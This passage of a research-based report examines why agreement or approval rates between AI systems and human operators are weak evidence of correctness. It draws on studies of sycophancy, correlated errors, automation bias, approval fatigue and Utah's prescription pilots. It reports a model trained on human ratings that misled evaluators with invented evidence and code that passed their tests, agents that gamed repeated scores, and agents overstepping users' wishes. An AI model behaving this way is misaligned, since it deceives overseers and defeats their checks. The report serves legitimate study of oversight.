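| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

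Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the reward based on ratings of similar answers, the evaluators did worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed.

After training, the model's outputs were harder to judge. It supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but often failed the evaluator's first test. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they still used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs, at 558 seconds compared with 540 before training.

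When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models had only about seven billion parameters and the time limits were short, so the size of the effect may be different for current systems and for operators with more time. Even so, an organisation that trains a system on its clerks' approvals should not treat a rise in those approvals as evidence that the system is ready for autonomy, because the rise may not come from more correct work.

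### Sycophancy

A model can also raise agreement by shifting its answer towards a view the user has already stated, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Unlike imitation, sycophancy doesn't require the model to have learned anything about the person beforehand.

Suppose the clerk is 90% accurate and the system 95%, with independent errors, so that they agree on 86% of invoices. Then suppose the system can read the clerk's comments in the file, such as "looks fine to me", and on a random half of the invoices it replaces its own answer with the clerk's. Agreement rises to 93% (half of 86% plus half of 100%), while the system's accuracy falls to 92.5%. If the clerk were more accurate than the system, deferring would raise accuracy, but the extra agreement would still not show what the system can do alone.

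Keough measured how sycophancy relates to truthfulness in eight versions of Google's Gemini, using 350 prompts designed to invite agreement. Some contained false premises, and in others the user claimed to be an expert or demanded praise. An AI judge scored 8,830 responses for sycophancy and for untruthfulness, each from 1 to 5. The overall correlation between the two scores was 0.40, and it was higher in the newest generation of models (0.50) than in the oldest (0.30). A plain instruction not to agree with false premises reduced the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16.

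The correlation between the sycophancy and truthfulness scores is weak evidence of an effect on accuracy. One of the tested models assigned both scores, without an answer key. The definitions also overlap, since agreeing with a user's error counts as untruthful and endorsing a false premise counts as sycophantic. A cleaner test would be to ask each question with and without the user's opinion and compare the answers with known correct ones.

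This kind of agreement is easier to prevent than imitation. The manager has to remove comments, provisional approvals and email threads from what the system reads during the trial, so that it decides without seeing the clerk's view.

### The hidden answer key

In three studies, researchers could separate imitation and persuasion from correctness because they had answers that the supervisors lacked. Goldberg's psychologists rated patients without the hospitals' diagnoses, Burns and colleagues' small models labelled examples without the correct labels, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged programs without the full set of tests. The researchers could then see what each system did on the cases that its supervisor got wrong.

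An accounts department can build such a key by having an auditor trace a random sample of invoices to delivery notes and bank records, and withholding the results from both the clerk and the system's developers. A more accurate clerk requires a larger sample, because the auditor has to check more invoices to find the same number of mistakes. If the clerk is 90% accurate, 100 invoices should include about ten mistakes, but finding that many takes about 1,000 invoices if the clerk is 99% accurate.

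The developers must not use the key to improve the system either. In Anthropic's experiment, some agents that received repeated scores found ways to do well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it and ignore the supervisor. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but had to inspect the methods as well as the scores to do so.

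These experiments also depend on someone being able to find the right answer. The researchers deliberately weakened their supervisors, by using small models or setting short time limits, and kept better information for themselves. An auditor with bank records has the same advantage over a clerk. If nobody can tell whether the camera in the vault shows the real diamond, nobody can write the answer key, so the human simulator and the direct translator can't be told apart by their answers.

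## Errors that people and AI systems share

A system can repeat the clerk's mistakes even if it has never seen the clerk's decisions and the clerk works blind. If a delivery never arrived but the warehouse recorded it as received, both will pay the invoice because neither has the information needed to catch the error. A misleading cue, such as the forged letterhead in the earlier example, can fool both. If the company's list of approved suppliers still includes a firm that has closed, both will rely on the same wrong entry. And if the system's training data included the textbooks the clerk learned bookkeeping from, both may apply the same outdated tax rule.

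Some cues affect people and AI systems alike. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and language models more or less accurate. One cue can also mislead several models at once. A riddle from Kenya asks for the "home of the Lunatic Express", and the answer is the Railway Museum in Nairobi. Nguyen, Hu and colleagues found in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) that several models named the Uganda Railway instead, apparently because they matched "Lunatic Express" to the railway and missed the word "home".

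### Overlap beyond what accuracy predicts

Two accurate judges will be right together on most cases whether or not their mistakes are related. To find out whether they share errors, researchers have to subtract the overlap that accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a score called *error consistency*:

error consistency = (O − E) / (1 − E)

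O is the share of cases on which both judges are right or both are wrong. E is the share expected if their errors were independent, hm + (1 − h)(1 − m), as in the earlier formula for agreement. The score is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer is right, so it requires an answer key. For a clerk who is 90% accurate and a system that is 95% accurate, E is 86%. If their errors are independent, the score is 0. If the clerk is also wrong on every case the system gets wrong, O is 95% and the score is 0.64.

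The score becomes hard to interpret when one judge is very accurate. Suppose the system is right on 99% of invoices and the clerk repeats every one of its mistakes. E is now 89.2% and O is 91%, so the score is only 0.17, even though the clerk would catch none of the system's errors. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that a model's error consistency with people necessarily approaches 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. A low score for a highly accurate system is therefore not evidence that a person would notice its errors.

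### Overlap between people and AI systems

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used error consistency to compare people with 16 image-recognition networks. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and people sorted it into one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. The researchers altered many of the pictures to make them difficult, for example by giving an object the surface texture of another. On those pictures, two people scored 0.33 on average. A person and a standard network, ResNet-50, scored only 0.07. ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble primate vision scored 0.71 with each other.

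All the networks had learned from the same collection of photographs, and they made similar mistakes even when their designs were quite different. A person would have been a much better check on one of these networks than a second network.

More recent models make errors more like people's, at least on some pictures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed a later experiment with 52 networks and confirmed that people's errors still matched other people's better than the networks' errors did. The margins of error were too wide to show which networks were most like people. *LAION-C* (2025) found scores of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models on a new set of distorted images. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), the strongest current models reached 0.54 to 0.59 on silhouettes, above the average for two people. These experiments used different pictures, so the scores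 don't form a single trend. But the silhouette result means that a person can no longer be assumed to make different mistakes from a model.

Greater accuracy doesn't always make a model's errors more like people's. In the silhouette experiment, the vision model SigLIP was more accurate than the people, but its successes and failures had a correlation of 0.53 with how many people got each picture right. For the language model Claude Opus 4.6, the correlation was 0.81.

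The overlap also depends on the task. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared people's and models' errors on six chart-reading tests. It split the people into random halves and found that the two halves' errors matched each other far more closely than any model's errors matched people's. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that people were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%). The order was reversed for the 18 models, which scored 98% on mathematical questions and 83% on images. Only the order is comparable, because the models' results cover a smaller set of questions and the question writers were trying to make models fail. Within a category, a person and a model could still fail on the same images.

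*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that language models make the same kinds of mistake as people, in similar proportions, on abstract reasoning tasks. This is weaker evidence of shared errors than mistakes on the same cases would be, because a clerk and a system might both misread dates but on different invoices.

None of these experiments compared a system with an operator doing ordinary work, so the manager can't get a figure for the clerk from them.

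### Overlap between language models

Most research on shared errors in language models compares models with each other, not with people. It is directly relevant to a company that wants one AI system to check another, but only indirectly relevant to a company that compares an AI system with a human operator.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from MMLU, the test set described earlier, and of 349 models to another 12,032 questions. On the MMLU questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second set, which mostly had ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

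Models agreed on more of their errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

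Some of this overlap may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option will attract many models for the same reason it attracts students. Mistakes in MMLU's answer key also inflate the figure, because two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error if the key is wrong. The most accurate models make few other mistakes, so these false errors are a larger share of their total, which could partly explain why overlap rises with accuracy.

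Goel and colleagues developed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct two weaknesses of error consistency. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match, so two models that are always wrong get a perfect score even if they never give the same answer. It also ignores confidence, so a model that gives "pay" a 51% probability and one that gives it 49% count as disagreeing, although their probabilities are nearly the same.

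CAPA has the same form, (O − E) / (1 − E), but calculates both terms from probabilities. For each question, the researcher multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. O is the average of these sums over all questions. E is the agreement expected from two independent models that give the right answer the same average probability as the real ones and divide the rest evenly among the wrong options. If two models give the right answer an average probability of 80% on questions with four options, then

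E = 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3 = 0.653

An observed agreement of 0.74 would give a CAPA of 0.25. A score of 0 would mean that the models agree no more than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions that more accurate models still get wrong doesn't seem to explain the trend.

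Neither study shows how much error gets past a pair of models, which depends on how often each is wrong as well as on how similar their mistakes are. Gorbett and colleagues separated these two influences. They define *false agreement* as both models accepting the same false claim, and measure it as a share of all false claims. If e₁ and e₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

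false agreement = e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

The researchers tested pairs drawn from 15 openly available models on five data sets. They recorded each model's output, which was its yes-or-no answer when asked if a claim was true. They also used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. The models tended to say yes too readily, which raised false agreement for outputs to 30.2%. The researchers therefore adjusted the threshold so that outputs and probes accepted the same share of claims.

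| Verdicts read from | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlated errors | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Probes reduced false agreement by 4.2 percentage points, of which 3.9 came from the first term. The correlation between errors was slightly higher for probes, at 0.28 compared with 0.25. Gorbett and colleagues therefore credit the improvement to accuracy rather than independence. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled claims and the models were not.

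### Forecasters and reviewers

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher correlation between models' errors. Spiro asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research.

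That comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. Subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes their errors correlated even if the forecasters share no bias. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have a correlation of 1, because their errors would be identical. The models' correlation therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were as well as any shared bias. The human range comes from other research rather than from forecasts on the same 568 questions, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.77 is specific to the models.

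Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts. They also moved towards the eventual outcomes, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no statistically significant influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters may also be unusually hard to influence, since their combined forecasts were considerably more accurate than any of the models'.

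A third comparison suggests that the models may instead have picked up the bias from people. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, the community overestimated the chance of "yes" most on technology questions, by 25 percentage points, and the models overestimated it by the same amount. Across five subject areas, the correlation between the community's bias and the models' was 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only five subject areas and 16 technology questions, and the correlation was just short of statistical significance. On questions that closed after the release, the correlation fell to −0.28, although the change could be due to chance.

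AI reviewers of scientific papers overlapped much less in the errors they found. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in recent papers and recorded which ones each reviewer found. On 177 errors in astrophysics papers, the correlations between six reviewers' detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. The two most similar reviewers were a hosted reviewing service and a set of models given a one-sentence request for a referee report.

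Two of the best reviewers, Skepthical and Claude Code, had a correlation of only 0.27 in which errors they found. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has to retrieve and read cited papers. Claude Code, a coding agent, followed the same detailed instructions but never retrieved a cited paper. It instead wrote and ran its own programs to check figures. Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors and Claude Code found 61.0%. The formula for false agreement also applies to missed errors, and it implies that about 17% of the errors were missed by both reviewers. That share would have been 11% if the reviewers were independent, while Skepthical alone missed 29%.

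The reviewers' different information sources and tools are a likely reason for the low overlap, though Skepthical also combined models from three companies. For two of the other reviewers, the researchers counted an error as found if any of three companies' models had found it. The correlations therefore don't measure how much individual models from different companies overlap. The errors were also artificial, and real mistakes in papers may be harder for every reviewer to notice for the same reasons.

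### What a second AI reviewer adds

People already use a second AI system for reassurance. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers and report that agreement between two agents increased developers' trust when the work was unfamiliar. As evidence, they quote one developer, who gives both agents the same prompt and says, "If both are showing similar things, I have higher confidence". The interviews don't show how common this habit is. A developer doing unfamiliar work is also poorly equipped to notice an error that both agents make.

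Nguyen and colleagues had two AI judges mark answers to riddles from dozens of cultures, and compared their marks with those of native speakers. Each judge agreed with the native speakers about as well as the native speakers agreed with each other. When the two judges disagreed, two native speakers also disagreed 27% of the time, compared with about 3% when the judges agreed. Disagreement between AI systems can therefore help a company find hard cases.

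Agreement between the judges was a less reliable sign that an answer was right. The two judges came from different developers, Google and DeepSeek, but shared about two-thirds of their errors. They were especially lenient towards strong models. Both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that native speakers had rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected answers from GPT-5.5. Each judge also rejected more than a quarter of the answers that native speakers had marked as valid alternatives to the expected one.

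A reviewer may also favour systems that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Even after controlling for accuracy, they found that the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the key made less accurate models look better than they were, because shared mistakes counted as correct. More accurate models looked worse than they were, as they do when a company treats an operator's decisions as the key.

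To apply the formula for false agreement to invoices, suppose an AI system pays 20 of every 100 invoices that should be held, and a second system checks its payments. In the experiments with probes, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

| Second reviewer | Bad invoices that both systems miss, per 100 |
|---|---|
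| Same family, misses 20% | 10 |
| Different family, misses 20% | 8 |
| Same family, misses 10% | 6 |
| Independent errors, misses 20% | 4 |

Any of these reviewers is better than none, since without one all 20 bad invoices would get through. But a manager who assumed the two systems' errors were independent would expect four to get past both, when the true number could be eight or more. Choosing a reviewer that misses half as many bad invoices helps more here than choosing one from another model family.

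Independence is also of limited use when both reviewers are weak. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 47% of the planted citation errors and Claude Code found 27%. Their results had a correlation of only about 0.04, but the two together would still have missed about 40% of the errors.

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing systems from different families made little difference. With one type of probe, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another it was 8.4% within and 8.9% across. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A system from one company may not catch the mistakes of a system from another, so the manager would have to test the particular pair on invoices whose right answers are known.

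## What happens when the operator sees the AI's proposal first

Suppose the accounts clerk no longer decides blind, but sees the system's proposal to "pay" or "hold" next to each invoice and accepts or changes it. This takes less work than two separate decisions, and coding agents have long asked for permission in much the same way. The manager's monthly percentage is now an approval rate, which depends on how the proposals influence the clerk as well as on how good they are.

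### How a suggestion changes the answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied anchoring in 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw the AI's answers alongside each X-ray. The other group recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them. Radiologists in the second group agreed with the AI less often, whether or not the AI was right, and rarely changed their first answers.

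Anchoring on the AI improved the radiologists' diagnoses only marginally, even though the AI was more accurate than they were, because they accepted its mistakes too. Anchoring was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings, which suggests that people rely less on a suggestion when they know a mistake would be serious. Other radiologists had disagreed about most of the X-rays, and the effect may be smaller on routine images.

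The radiologists took no longer overall when they recorded their own answer first. A manager could therefore measure how often the clerk independently agrees with the system, with little extra time, by hiding the system's answer until the clerk has entered one. The order matters just as much for the physicians who review prescriptions in Utah's pilots.

Anchoring can also distort the labels that developers use to measure a model's accuracy. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotes from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Many of those who saw a language model's suggested labels adopted them, which shifted the majority labels towards the model's. The same model answers then scored significantly higher against these labels than against labels from people who had seen no suggestions.

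The annotators who saw suggestions were still paying attention. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others and spent longer on each quote, though perhaps partly because they had an extra question to answer. They also felt more confident. Many quotes had several defensible labels, and a suggestion probably has the most influence in such cases because the person has no strong reason to reject it.

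Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, note that studies of trust in AI commonly measure how much users rely on a system by counting how often they agree with it and follow it. In such a study, an approval rate of 97% would describe the users' behaviour. A company that treats the same figure as the system's accuracy is assuming that its users' reliance is justified, which it needs to test.

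### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems, even when other evidence contradicts them. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) measured this bias in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

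| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the figures can't be applied directly to clinical practice because the system was simulated. A real product would presumably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. Its users would have fewer errors to catch, but they would also be reminded less often to look for them.

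*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, tested the same readers with and without a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases alone, then interpreted them again with AI support six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they could see its output. Their median rate of agreement with the AI's mistakes therefore rose from 29% to 61%.

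The readers treated false alarms differently. On 14 cases where the AI had wrongly marked something as suspicious, they correctly cleared 21% on their own and 39% with the AI, so their agreement with its false alarms fell from 79% to 61%. The researchers think that readers searched less thoroughly when the AI failed to highlight the right area (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). A reader can examine the spot that a false alarm marks, but has no such prompt when the AI misses a cancer. Similarly, a clerk in the accounts department will look again at an invoice the AI wrongly marks "hold" but has no reason to recheck one it wrongly marks "pay", which is usually the more expensive mistake.

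All the readers did the unaided round first, so they may have become more reluctant to call women back for tests by the second round. That alone would have made them miss more cancers and clear more false alarms. Eye-tracking somewhat supports the researchers' account, since the readers' gaze patterns changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. The changes were small, though, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more than a screening clinic would expect.

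Experience seems to protect people better against false alarms than against omissions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the share of brain scan readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% when the AI gave false findings. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The study had only nine readers, but its result is consistent with that of the experienced NHS readers, who dismissed more false alarms with the AI and still missed more cancers.

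### The effort of checking

Checking a proposal properly takes time, and when the system is usually right, most checks find no error. Readers in the NHS experiment typically took 25 seconds over a case with no AI marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

The difference can be much larger when the operator has to check a whole piece of work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't,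 they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking operators how confident they are would therefore reveal little about whether they had missed a defect.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on repairs, so checking alone took less than that. But if checking did take five minutes per proposal and one proposal in 100 was wrong, the operator would spend more than eight hours checking for every mistake found. If the system improved until one in 1,000 was wrong, it would be more than 80 hours. The better the system gets, the less reason the operator has to check. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Approvals can therefore become weaker evidence while the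 approval rate is rising.

A visible failure can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a task on which the agent had obviously failed, participants dealt with it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they dealt with it in 1 of 11. These samples are small, but the difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty.

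### One planted command for each of 1,053 testers

The largest experiment on approval comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. The agent can ask its user to approve each command before running it. In "auto mode", a separate AI model called a *classifier* decides whether to allow or block each command instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people.

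Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

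The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
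| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier agreed on 247 of the 1,053 commands (137 + 110), or 23%. A company that granted autonomy only to systems that agreed with the operator would have rejected this classifier and preferred one that allowed every command, which would have agreed with the testers on 910 commands, or 86%.

Dangerous commands are rare in everyday use, so the overall agreement rate would hide this disagreement, as in the earlier example of blocked payments. If one command in 100 were dangerous and both judges allowed all the others, they would still agree more than 99% of the time.

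The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, they blocked six, or about 5%. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate didn't change with session length. The testers' attention seems to have declined with repetition, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

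Operators in general may not catch dangerous actions at the 13.6% rate found here. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a destructive command than a developer would, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made some of them more careful.

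The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it measured how many each judge stopped but not how many safe commands each wrongly blocked. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier of the time wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action, and that it did not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. The tester study compares the classifier with ordinary clicking, which is a much lower standard than careful review.

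People can do considerably better with different prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. In one version, 34 people had to approve every action. Each saw 18 requests in plain language, seven of which went beyond the tasks they had set. They approved 94% of the actions the tasks required and 40% of those that went beyond the tasks. They had good reason to keep reading, because more than a third of the requests were of the second kind. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been happy for it to do that.

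These studies report very different rates of blocking, but the difference barely changes the approval rate. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are wrong, and the operator approves all 990 good ones. The approval rate will be between 99% and 100%, however many of the wrong proposals the operator blocks.

| Share of wrong proposals the operator blocks | Wrong proposals that go through, out of 10 | Approval rate |
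|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 99.0% |
| 60%, as in Yan's study | 4 | 99.4% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study | 8.6 | 99.86% |
| 5%, as in Anthropic's study after 50 prompts | 9.5 | 99.95% |

The system is equally good in every row, but the least careful operator gives it the highest approval rate. With a 99.5% threshold, the system would fail under the two more careful operators and pass under the other two. A company can check how careful its operator is by planting known cases, as Anthropic did.

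### What users of coding agents approve and reject

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. This suggests that many people click by reflex, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, the rate could also be high because most prompts are for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate doesn't show whether users would stop a dangerous command. If users blocked every unsafe command and approved every safe one, a 3% rejection rate means that 3% of commands were unsafe. If they still approved every safe one but blocked only 13.6% of unsafe commands, as the testers did, it means that 22% were unsafe (0.03 / 0.136). That is implausibly high for everyday programming, so most of the approvals were probably correct, but the safe commands would have been just as safe without the prompt.

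Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for carrying out a task, so they are willing to disagree with it. This doesn't prove that they neglect the permission prompts. Users may want to change a plan's design choices or priorities even when nothing is unsafe, whereas a request to run the tests usually doesn't involve such choices. Scrutinising the plan also helps only if the agent then follows it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers reviewing an agent's work often treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done.

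The prompts can make careful review difficult. *Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from approving request after request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effects clear. For example, a user who approves running a setup script authorises whatever code it contains, and reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help much because the prompt doesn't show that code.

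People also approve because they want to get on with their work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Many users also avoid the prompts, and actions that run without a prompt are missing from the approval record. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off.

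Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but an AI model graded the harm, and users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

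### How supervision changes with experience

Users who have worked with the agent for longer give it more freedom and also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent approve everything in 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

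Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed how they supervise. A new user approves each step and so has little need to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the drop in approvals is harmless because experienced users are supervising more efficiently.

The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users are still watching, but only some interruptions involve catching a mistake. In a sample that Anthropic analysed, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored their agents in real time, and mostly skimmed when they did. Even among the experienced Claude Code users, about 91%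 of turns ran without interruption, and the user may or may not have been watching those turns.

A fall in human interventions is more informative when there is also data on the agent's success rate. In Anthropic's internal data, the average number of human interventions per session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more likely that people intervened less because the agent needed less help.

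## Agreement thresholds in Utah's AI prescription pilots

Utah allows AI systems to renew prescriptions on their own if they meet certain requirements, and one of the main requirements is agreement with physicians. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can suspend particular rules for a company while that company tests an AI product. Two companies have used this arrangement for renewals. Doctronic's pilot, announced in January 2026, covers 191 common drugs for conditions such as asthma and high blood pressure. Legion Health's covers psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, for patients who are already stable on them. Neither system may start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

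The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The conditions in Utah's agreements with the companies therefore matter a great deal.

A patient who wants a renewal from Doctronic proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

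### How a system moves up

In both pilots, physicians review every renewal at first and a sample in the final stage. The Doctronic column below comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and the Legion column comes from a Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet.

| Phase | Doctronic | Legion |
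|---|---|---|
| 1. Physicians review every case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients, no agreement figure set | First 250 requests, agreement above 98% |
| 2. Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, no agreement figure set | Next 1,000 requests, agreement above 99% |
| 3. Physicians review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

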